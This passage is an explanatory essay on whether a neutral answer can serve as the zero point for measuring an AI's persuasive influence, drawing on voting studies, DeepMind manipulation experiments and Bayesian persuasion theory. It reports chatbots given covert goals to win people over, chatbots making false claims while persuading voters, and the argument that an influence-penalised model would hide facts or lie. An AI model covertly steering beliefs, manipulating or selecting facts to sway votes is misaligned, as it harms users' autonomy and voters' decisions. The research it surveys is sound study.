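# Can a neutral answer serve as the zero point of an AI's persuasive influence?

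## What is a zero point of influence, and why propose a neutral answer?

The persuasive influence of an AI system is the difference its answers make to what people believe or do. This is the difference between what people think after reading an answer and what the same people would have thought in a reference case that counts as no influence. That reference case is the zero point, or baseline. One proposal is to use a neutral answer as the baseline, meaning one that favours no side of the question.

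Take a voter in a city that is about to hold a referendum on rent control. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour) she rates the measure at 50, and she asks an AI assistant about it. After reading the reply she rates it at 64. It would be hasty to put all 14 points down to the assistant, since she might have drifted part of the way anyway, after ten minutes' thought or a look at the leaflet on her kitchen table. Influence is the gap between where she ended up and where she would have ended up in the reference case:

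I(a) = E[Y | a] − E[Y | a0]

Here Y is the voter's opinion or her vote (1 for yes, 0 for no), a is the assistant's answer, and a0 is the reference answer. E is the expected value, in practice the average over many voters like her. The formula needs an average because the same person can't read each answer without having seen the other. Experimenters therefore randomly assign one group to read a and another to read a0, and the gap between the two group averages estimates I(a). If voters chose which answer to read, tenants might ask for the case in favour and landlords for the case against, and the gap would partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

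When a is a0 itself, the two terms are identical, so I(a0) = 0 regardless of any facts about voters. Even if the reference answer shifted every reader by twenty points, it would still score zero, because its effect is subtracted from itself. The zero of the Celsius scale is also a stipulation. It marks the point where water freezes, although water at that point still holds plenty of heat.

Some invented figures show why the choice of zero point matters. Suppose voters like her stay at 50 if they get no answer, move to 56 after a factual summary of the measure, and to 64 after a plea in its favour.

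| What the voter receives | Average rating afterwards | Influence if silence is the zero point | Influence if the summary is the zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 50 | 0 | −6 |
| Factual summary | 56 | +6 | 0 |
| Plea for the measure | 64 | +14 | +8 |

Moving the zero point shifts every figure by the same six points. The difference between any two answers stays the same, so a researcher who only wants to know whether the plea persuades better than the summary can ignore the choice of zero point. But whether an answer has any influence, and in which direction, depends on that choice.

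### Who needs one

Anyone who measures persuasion has to choose a reference case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a model that had a covert goal of winning them to one side, while a comparison group read static information cards. The cards were also slanted, because the researchers chose them to favour one outcome. The comparison therefore treats the cards' effect on beliefs as zero and measures how much more or less effect the model had. This seems reasonable for studying what conversation with a manipulative chatbot adds to a fixed text, but it would be the wrong baseline for measuring the chatbot's total effect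 on people's beliefs.

Designers who want to limit an AI's effect on human decisions, for instance by penalizing influence during training, need a zero point from which to measure that effect. Suppose no answer may shift the average rating by more than five points. If silence is the zero point, the factual summary breaks this rule because it raises the average by six points. If the summary is the zero point instead, the summary is allowed and a refusal to answer breaks the rule, since it leaves the average six points lower.

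The same difficulty arises in deciding whether an AI is partly responsible for the act of a person it advised. Suppose the voter follows the averages in the table and votes yes whenever her rating passes 55. She reads the plea and votes yes. The assistant caused that vote if we compare the plea with silence, since she would have stayed at 50, but not if we compare it with the summary, since she would have reached 56 and voted yes anyway. Responsibility surely requires more than such a comparison, but it is hard to see how to assign it without one, and here the result depends on the choice of a0 even though every fact about the voter stays the same.

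### Why silence is an awkward reference

Silence is a natural zero point for a television advertisement, because most people are not watching it most of the time. An assistant is different because the voter has asked it something, and companies build it to reply. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts to see whether its assistant Claude would search the web when people asked about candidates, polling and voting procedures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, who remembered that OpenAI's ChatGPT had flatly refused when he tried to raise politics with it before. In September 2026 ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose, and added that it should not tell him how to vote.

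How many people ask AI chatbots for election information is uncertain. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that put the share at 8 percent of US adults. Another survey gives 40 percent, depending on how the question is asked. People who do ask can rely heavily on the answers. *‘Who should I vote for?’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Robert Siebelink of California, who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and filled it in within half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore cut her research from about 20 hours to one.

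Chatbots may refuse to recommend a candidate at first, but they often name one once the user says more. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three voters and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined, but after two or three prompts, including one that said the user was in a hurry, all except Google's Gemini listed candidates. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports on a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in October. Of these users, 36 percent asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent.

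An audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), had a very different result. In the last days before the vote, 160 ChatGPT users asked fixed questions through their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The most likely reason for the difference is the length of the exchange. The Princeton questions named a single priority, whereas the Yale participants could keep talking until they had told the assistant a good deal about themselves. The assistant replied in both studies, and a reference case in which it says nothing would rarely occur in practice.

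Silence has further defects as a zero point. The voter's views can still change when the assistant says nothing. If it refuses to discuss rent control, she turns to a search engine, a neighbour or the landlords' leaflet, so E[Y | silence] depends on who spent most on leaflets. The same answer would then have more influence in one city than in another. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a related point in the same New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, urging people to ask what the alternative to a chatbot is.

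The other defect is that every useful answer scores as influence. Suppose the assistant tells the voter, correctly, that the measure exempts her building, and her rating drops to 40. Measured against silence, that is ten points of influence, the same as if the assistant had bullied her into the change. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) argues that if engineers trained a model until conversations with it left voting intentions unchanged, the model would hide facts, argue against good reasons or lie to keep people from changing their minds. It would do so because the training counts every change of mind as a fault.

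### What "neutral" can mean

A neutral answer looks like the natural replacement. It allows one reply to be compared with another. It also includes the information the voter asked for in the reference case, so that only a push beyond that information counts as influence. The companies describe their aims in similar terms. OpenAI wants ChatGPT's responses to stay "politically neutral", and Anthropic wants Claude's to help people reach their own conclusions. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, made the same distinction when he told NPR that a chatbot may give information but should not recommend a vote.

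An answer could be called neutral because it is factual or because it is balanced. A factual answer contains only true statements, with no recommendation or value judgement. For example, it could list the measure's 3 percent cap on yearly rent increases and its exemption for new buildings. A balanced answer presents the opposing sides and treats them equally by some stated criterion, such as giving the tenants' case and the landlords' case a hundred words each. An answer can be factual without being balanced if it includes only true statements that help the tenants' campaign, and it can be balanced without being factual if it gives equal space to two dubious forecasts.

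Three senses of neutrality underlie both kinds. Neutrality of aim means that the speaker does not intend to favour a side. For an AI, the designers' intentions and the instructions it runs on are easier to examine than any intentions of its own. Neutrality of treatment means that the text handles the sides alike in some respect, such as space, tone or quality of argument. Neutrality of effect means that the answer leaves no side better or worse off in readers' opinions or choices.

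A language model can shift people's political views without being told to persuade them. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The models were instructed only to converse and to include their own "subjective thoughts". People of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. However, asking a model to share its opinions is not the same as giving it a neutral aim.

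An answer can treat both sides evenly and still move readers toward one of them. Stray defines neutrality as maximum equal approval, which picks the answer that opposing groups approve of equally, at the highest level both can reach. Approving means agreeing that the text fairly includes their view. Stray points out that such an answer may be very persuasive. If the tenants have the better arguments on rent control, for example, a fair presentation of both cases will win votes for the tenants. A lopsided text can also have an even effect, because engineers could tune it until the average rating comes out at 50.

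Whether treatment looks even can depend on how it is measured. When participants in the CITP Blog audit switched on ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations, the researchers found no substantial difference in its tone or in the political leaning of its sources. But the slant of its answers, as rated by two AI judges, moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This shift is small and seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

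An answer can be neutral in its average effect and still move every voter. If it raises half the city's voters by ten points and lowers the other half by ten, I(a) = 0 on average and neither campaign comes out ahead. Neutrality of effect also needs a starting point, because "better or worse off" presupposes one. The philosopher Joseph Raz met this difficulty when he tried to say what it is to help or hinder someone.

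### Informing, persuading and manipulating

The formula measures the size of a shift but not how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this openly, through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Informing differs from both because someone who merely informs passes on facts without trying to change the person's beliefs or behaviour in either direction.

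In the rent-control case, the assistant informs the voter if it reports the exemption for new buildings. It persuades her if it argues that the exemption will keep builders building and that she should therefore vote yes. It manipulates her if it falsely tells her that all her neighbours have made up their minds. Any of these could raise her rating by eight points. Failed manipulation scores zero, but Akbulut and colleagues still count the attempt as a harm because it disregards the person's autonomy. In their experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

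With a neutral answer as a0, the measure excludes the effect of informing people, provided that the neutral answer already contains the information. It still counts persuasion and manipulation together. The proposal's strongest attraction is probably that it promises to draw the line between informing people and persuading or manipulating them, which is where many people would want it.

### Three tests

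Whether the neutral answer can serve as the zero point depends first on whether it leaves people's views unchanged. In the invented figures, the summary moves voters from 50 to 56. Influence can still be measured from there, but "zero influence" then includes a six-point shift that someone has decided not to count. Checking for such a shift uses silence as a second reference, with the defects described above, and there may be no way to check without it.

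Second, there must be only one neutral answer, or at least all neutral answers must have the same effect. Suppose another, equally factual summary of the rent-control measure leaves voters at 61. Measured against that summary, the plea's influence falls from eight points to three, so a company that wants a low figure could choose it as the zero point. Competing summaries are easy to find. For Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude said the measure would give candidates more funding choices, but the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics.

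An assistant's default answer does not provide a fixed zero point, because defaults change. About a week after the midterms, the Princeton team repeated its audit with 167 users and put the questions in the past tense where that made sense. The number of answers that named a better match for the user's priorities rose to 34 of 616, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the change of tense caused the increase.

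The remaining test is whether anyone can check that a given answer is neutral. Outsiders can't easily see a company's aim, and measuring an answer's effect takes an experiment with many readers. Treatment is visible in the answer itself, but a personalised answer appears on one user's screen, so the Princeton team had to recruit volunteers and install an extension in their browsers to read any. The team then relied on two AI models, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, to judge slant. A government may also want to be the judge. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic, the Trump administration would, for now, decide what counts as ideological.

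## Do purely factual answers leave opinions where they were?

The rent-control example, in which a factual summary moved voters from 50 to 56, used invented figures, but experiments suggest that real factual answers often shift opinions too. The size of the shift is harder to say, because each measurement needs its own zero point and experimenters have chosen very different ones.

### What experiments count as zero

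The control condition is what the comparison group receives instead of the answer under study. Any change of opinion in that group counts as zero influence.

The simplest control is unrelated to the issue being argued. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which chatbots argued about the US minimum wage or about in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The control group watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and a short campaign video with a human advocate raised it by 13.5. A campaign manager deciding whether to replace her videos with a chatbot would use the video as her zero point,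 which puts the chatbots' influence at only about seven points.

Comparing an AI conversation to a blank page would not isolate the effect of what the AI says, because people who chat also spend several minutes typing and may want to please whoever is running the study. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) therefore had their control group talk with an AI about something else: the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. This control also accounts for regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for their extreme ratings to give milder ones the second time. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points out of 100 in this group, a drop that would otherwise have been attributed to the AI.

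Other researchers give the control group something to read on the question under study, so the zero point is itself an answer that may change opinions. The clearest case is a set of experiments at Google DeepMind, in which Akbulut and colleagues used slanted information cards. In the health experiments, participants compared two invented supplements, and each person in the control group read three reviews praising one product and three criticising the other.

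The other participants talked with a model that had the same kind of goal. One version had explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, while the other had only the covert goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a participant moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already leaned to, for instance from 60 to 80. This measure leaves out people who initially leaned against the side that the AI or the cards favoured. The researchers compared the odds of strengthening (the number of people whose belief strengthened divided by the number whose belief did not) between the AI and card groups. An odds ratio of 1 means that the AI strengthened beliefs as often as the cards did.

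| Domain | Belief strengthened after the cards | Belief strengthened after the AI with only a goal | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16.8% | 41.7% | 3.53 |
| Public policy | 46.8% | 55.1% | 1.39 |
| Health | 57.7% | 50.0% | 0.73 |

In health, the AI strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73. Even so, half of the participants who began neutral or already leaning the AI's way moved substantially further in its direction, so the low odds ratio doesn't show that the AI put people off the product it was promoting. That share was larger than in finance, where the odds ratio makes the AI look most powerful. If the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards, the same conversations would have produced an odds ratio of nearly 5. Among participants who began on the opposite side, though, the AI won over a smaller share in health (41 percent) than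 in finance (62 percent).

The topics and the participants' starting views differed between domains, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Akbulut and colleagues say the AI may have done poorly because the health cards were strong, and suggest that reviews from a focus group appealed to people more than analysts' opinions or search results. Another possible reason is that safety training made the model's health advice dull, since participants rated the model more repetitive and less helpful in that domain. The study had no group that read nothing, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

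### An AI with instructions to inform

Measuring a factual answer's effect on opinion requires a control that isn't itself an argument and, ideally, a persuasive version of the same answer for comparison. *Just the Facts* comes close to having both. It reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults, each of whom described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why. A language model condensed each response into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or more, and their average starting rating in the first experiment was about 82. They then had three rounds of conversation with an AI and rated the statement again.

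In the standard version, the researchers instructed the AI to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. They then changed one feature at a time.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard persuasion | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI's task was to inform | 11.6 |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
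| Concise | The AI had to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the statement before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
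| Standard persuasion | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single Message | Participants read one tailored message and did not chat | 11.8 |
| Control | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The Just-the-Facts version matters most here because its instructions didn't mention persuasion. They asked for accurate information about the state of the evidence, including the key claims for the theory and why each was true or false. Belief fell by 11.62 points, slightly more than under the instruction to persuade. Adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the estimated gap is about half a point, with a wide 95 percent credible interval of −3.73 to 4.88. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so an instruction to inform might still weaken the effect by a third without being detected, but it clearly didn't bring the effect close to zero.

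The instruction to persuade added rapport but did not make the effect larger. Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the opening message of each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five. The informing AI offered about as much factual rebuttal as the persuading one but 1.42 standard deviations less rapport. Among the versions they compared, one standard deviation more factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.85-point fall in belief, while rapport was practically unrelated to the change in belief. These are correlations within conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups. However, they are consistent with the Concise result, in which the AI used half as many words but kept most of its evidence, and belief fell at least as far.

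The No Facts version reduced belief by only 3.81 points, far less than the other versions. The AI still said that it considered the theory false, but it could not argue the point, and in 91 percent of its first messages it acknowledged the participant's feelings or asked them to think about people the events had harmed, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The lack of facts may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues warn that forbidding a language model to use facts may make it perform worse in general, and Costello and colleagues accept that their instruction removed sources, precision and reasoning along with the facts.

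In practice, the informing AI gave counterarguments and a verdict rather than a balanced answer. Its instructions required it to address the participant's own claims in detail and to say what the evidence implied about the truth of the theory as a whole, but not to set out the best case for the conspiracy. Its answer can still count as factual if its claims were true, because "the moon landings took place" is a statement of fact even when it settles an argument. For most of these theories, an accurate answer could hardly have been balanced. This limits what we can infer from the result about rent control, where accurate facts support both sides.

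The participants had no such warning about one-sidedness. In both the informing and the standard persuading versions, they read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The fall of nearly twelve points therefore occurred when the AI was meant to inform and participants had been told it was neutral.

### Accurate summaries of history

A milder test uses answers that contain no verdict and don't respond to anything the reader has said. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two episodes in US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 by the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of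 students of colour.

Each participant read about both events, either in text from Wikipedia or in one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers asked the model to act as a historian and teacher for the default version, with no political instruction. They gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from for the other two. All three AI versions kept to accurate facts. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

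Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summary 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, or two and a half points on a scale of 0 to 100. Readers of the deliberately liberal summary averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative one 3.36. Compared with Wikipedia, an ordinary request for historical facts therefore had roughly half the effect of a deliberately liberal summary.

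This effect is small, and there is some reason to doubt it. When Shu and colleagues looked separately at liberal, moderate and conservative readers, the default summary made no significant difference in any group. A real effect can go undetected in smaller groups because their estimates are less precise. But a further statistical check found moderate support for there being no effect in each group, which imprecision doesn't explain as easily. The experiment also covered only two events, though GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of many similar events, even when the researchers dropped the role of historian from its instructions.

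The study's senior author, Daniel Karell, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that such effects are modest but could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. That's possible, but a single-session experiment can't show it. The effects might equally fade with repeated exposure.

Everyone in the study read something before answering the questions, so the figures don't show which text moved people. The AI summary may have pushed readers to the left, Wikipedia may have pushed them to the right, or both may have pushed in the same direction, one more strongly than the other. Taking the AI summary as the zero point would make Wikipedia the influential text, with an effect of −0.1. Karell contrasts Wikipedia's openness about its editing with the opaque development of chatbots. Openness may be a reason to trust a text, but it doesn't show that reading the text leaves people's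 opinions unchanged.

A neutral tone does little to stop an answer from shifting opinions, either. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants read search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or a flattering tone. Flattery had its own effect, but the slant of the information had a larger one. Participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting were somewhat less influenced. The same text would presumably move readers less if they already knew what was in it, so even a fixed summary would affect some readers more than others.

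### Facts in political conversations

The largest experiments in this field tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, but their results bear on factual answers because of the methods the chatbots used. In December 2025 the journals *Science* and *Nature* each published such a study. The one in *Science*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, involved nearly 77,000 participants, 707 political issues and 19 language models, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Of the eight persuasion strategies it tested, filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. Chen and colleagues report that this strategy gained 2.26 percentage points over a plain instruction to persuade.

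Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found something similar in election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, they had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Voters' preferences shifted further than they typically do after video advertisements. The researchers attribute this to the AI's use of relevant facts and evidence, and found that it rarely used sophisticated psychological techniques. When they stopped the AI from making factual claims in the Canadian and Polish experiments, it became much less persuasive.

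"Facts" in these two studies means factual claims, some of them false. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) notes that the more persuasive the AI was, the more it got wrong or made up. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots were equally persuasive whether or not they told the truth. So true statements can move voters, but the size of the shift doesn't show whether the statements were true. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, unlike a voter who has simply asked a question.

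Chen and colleagues tested the fact-heavy instruction from the *Science* study on newer models and found no overall advantage. In their second experiment, the instruction raised the persuasive effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also rated the conversations for ten strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers were barely associated with changes of opinion, while calls to action, such as suggesting that someone call their state representative, had the strongest association. Because the chatbots chose these strategies during the conversation, they may have called for action mainly when someone was already changing their mind.

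This result weakens the claim that facts are the best means of persuasion, but it is much weaker evidence that facts don't change people's opinions. Even GPT-5's weakest combination, the one with the fact-heavy instruction, shifted opinions by eleven points relative to the control group.

An AI's effect on what people do may differ from its effect on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares support for a petition with signing it. In its first experiment, an instruction to use information about the issue increased support by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but had about the same effect as the others on signing (0.12). In the second experiment, this instruction was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, although it still increased them. A factual answer may therefore need separate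 zero points for opinions and actions, since an assistant could look influential by one measure and ordinary by the other.

Persuasion also depends on what people believe about the speaker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. The conversations were less persuasive when participants were warned that the model's training favoured sources close to the opposing party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a related result on 60 British policy issues. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and reproduced its instructions word for word. The control group talked with a persuasive chatbot without any disclosure. The card reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the less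 persuadable half of the issues and by 7.6 points on the other half, while a simple label made little difference.

In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling participants about the AI's persuasive aim had no detectable effect. The two results are probably compatible, because Costello and colleagues added only one sentence to the introduction, which resembles the ineffective label more than the detailed card. Their experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate reduction in persuasion. If suspicion makes the same true sentences less persuasive, the effect of a factual answer depends partly on the reputation of the company that supplies it. A scandal at that company would then shift the zero point even if the answer stayed the same.

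### Does learning a fact count as influence?

Someone who wants to keep the factual answer as the zero point can accept all these findings and deny that they matter. If a driver turns round after reading a sign that the bridge ahead is closed, the sign has changed her route, but it would be odd to complain that the highway department had influenced her. On this view, a man who gives up his doubts about the moon landings after learning from an AI that a rod held out the Apollo flag has used the AI like an encyclopaedia, and the fall of nearly twelve points measures how much people learned.

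There are good arguments for this view. Rational persuasion leaves people free to reject the evidence, so anyone who changes their mind is partly responsible for the change. Costello and colleagues conclude that many conspiracy believers respond to evidence far more than is usually assumed. Organisers of deliberative polls, who ask citizens for their views after briefing and discussion, likewise welcome changes of mind that follow learning.

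The standard reply is that the objection changes the question. How far an answer moved people is a question about amount. Whether it was all right to move them that way is a question about legitimacy, and an influence can be large and perfectly legitimate. A little algebra makes the distinction clearer. Let a be the answer under study, f a factual answer and s silence or an unrelated chat. Then:

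E[Y | a] − E[Y | s] = (E[Y | a] − E[Y | f]) + (E[Y | f] − E[Y | s])

The left-hand side is the whole effect of the answer. The first bracket is the part that remains when the factual answer is the zero point. The second bracket is the effect of the facts, which the objector wants to leave out.

The figures from *Just the Facts* can fill in the equation, though the result for the unrelated chat comes from the second experiment and a different model. Counting falls in belief as positive, the AI instructed to "very effectively persuade" people had a total effect of 10.9 − 1.4 = 9.5 points. The facts account for 11.6 − 1.4 = 10.2 points of this, which leaves −0.7 points for the AI's influence. Yet 16.5 percent of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. In the No Facts version, belief fell by 3.8 points, as intended, but the AI's influence works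 out at −7.8, as though it had pushed people towards the conspiracy.

An objector can accept these numbers. If the facts were true and caused all of the change in opinion, the persuading AI did nothing to its audience that an honest informant would not have done, so a score near zero is correct. A regulator who wants to forbid manipulation might prefer this score to the total effect, because the total effect would penalise good teaching. The reply shows that factual answers change opinions, but someone who only ever wanted to measure improper influence can agree with that.

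But such a person must now decide which effects are proper before measuring anything, a decision the zero point was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose the assistant tells every voter in the city that the rent-control measure exempts new buildings, when in fact the exemption lapses after five years. If that summary were the zero point, the mistake would by definition have had no influence on the referendum, however many votes it shifted. Counting those votes would require comparing the effect of the summary with that of giving no answer. Even if the summary were entirely correct, a city might reasonably want to know that one company's summary had moved its voters by six points.

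Fact-checking would catch plain mistakes, but it would not resolve the problem raised by the Yale experiment. If learning accurate facts never counts as influence, then neither GPT-4o nor Wikipedia influenced anybody, although their readers ended up with different opinions. The objector can reply that the difference came from emphasis, and that only the facts themselves are exempt. This is plausible, but it means we must decide which emphasis was right before we can tell which readers merely learned and which were steered.

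The problem is clearer with fact-heavy chatbots. Imagine one instructed to win votes for rent control using only true statements. Each statement might survive the voter's scrutiny, so the objection as it stands would require scoring the whole conversation at zero. Most people would be reluctant to accept that. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, supplies what seems to be the missing condition, that letting the better argument decide works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A speaker who chooses which true facts to mention can violate that condition without saying anything false. Once the objector adds it, an answer must contain the right selection of facts, as well as being factual, to serve as the zero point.

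## Can a choice among true facts steer a decision?

An assistant asked about rent control can draw on far more facts than fit in its reply. If it has forty true facts and room for ten, it could choose about 848 million different sets of ten, and each would be a factual answer. Longer replies help only up to a point, because readers have limited time and training. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. The details of that work would be valuable to a patient choosing between two doctors, but explaining them might take four years of medical school.

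### Relevant to what?

The obvious rule is to include the relevant facts and drop the rest. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines relevance exactly for a buyer facing a salesman. The buyer cares about one unknown, the product's quality, and information is relevant if it changes her estimate of that quality and therefore how much she buys. This definition works because the model fixes in advance what she cares about.

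Voters in a referendum on rent control care about different things. One tenant wants to know what will happen to her rent, her neighbour wants to know whether anyone will keep building flats, and a third voter objects to the city telling owners what to charge. If construction fell in another city after it capped rents, that fact could decide the neighbour's vote and leave the tenant's unchanged. More facts about rent control can't settle whether construction matters more than rents, so someone has to make that judgement before choosing the ten facts.

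The assistant could ask the voter what she cares about, as ChatGPT did when it offered to compare candidates by criteria the user chose. This is sensible because she then sets the standard of relevance. But people often ask about a measure because they don't yet know what is at stake, and the reply may shape what they come to care about. Even if she settles on a criterion such as rents, the assistant may have thirty facts to choose from.

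### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a selective speaker can change what a rational audience does without lying, even when the audience knows what he is doing.

In their main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or higher. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the result in full. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

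Without an investigation she always acquits, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction z of the innocent ones. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(guilty | report of "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7z)

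The top of the fraction is the share of all defendants who are guilty, and the bottom is the share who get a report of "guilty", rightly or wrongly. The fraction is at least 0.5 when 0.7z is at most 0.3, so z can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many "guilty" reports as possible, so he chooses 3/7. The judge is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and she convicts by assumption. (A slightly lower z would make her prefer to convict.) With z = 3/7, the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

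| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Just verdicts | Judge's average belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0.3 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0.3 |
| The prosecutor's test | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |

The judge knows that 70 of every 100 defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60. She makes no error of reasoning, since half of the people she convicts are guilty and she cannot tell which half. But she reaches 70 just verdicts, the same number she would have reached without the evidence by acquitting everyone.

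### Why average belief misses the effect

The judge's average belief is the same in every row. After the prosecutor's test, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 percent, so her average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The average is the same for any test if the judge follows Bayes's rule and understands how the test works. If she could predict that the evidence would raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

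The measured influence therefore depends on the choice of Y in the formula. With silence as the zero point, the test's influence is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 if Y is the judge's belief. If Y is instead her verdict, with 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, the influence is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

The two figures differ because the verdict changes only when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor raises her belief to exactly that level in 60 cases. In exchange, it falls to zero in the other 40, which does him no harm because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. If the judge instead set each sentence at ten years multiplied by the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be three years under every test, and the prosecutor would gain nothing by designing a test.

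Belief and action can move in opposite directions. Among the 70 innocent defendants, the judge's average belief in guilt falls from 0.3 to about 0.21, which is closer to the truth, but convictions rise from none to 30.

### One true fact or another

A vote can also depend on a threshold. In an invented example, each of 1,000 tenants will vote for rent control if she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that it covers her flat. The measure covers a flat only if the building dates from before 2000 and the landlord owns at least ten flats.

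| | Landlord owns ten or more flats | Landlord owns fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Built before 2000 | 300 tenants (covered) | 300 tenants |
| Built later | 350 tenants | 50 tenants |

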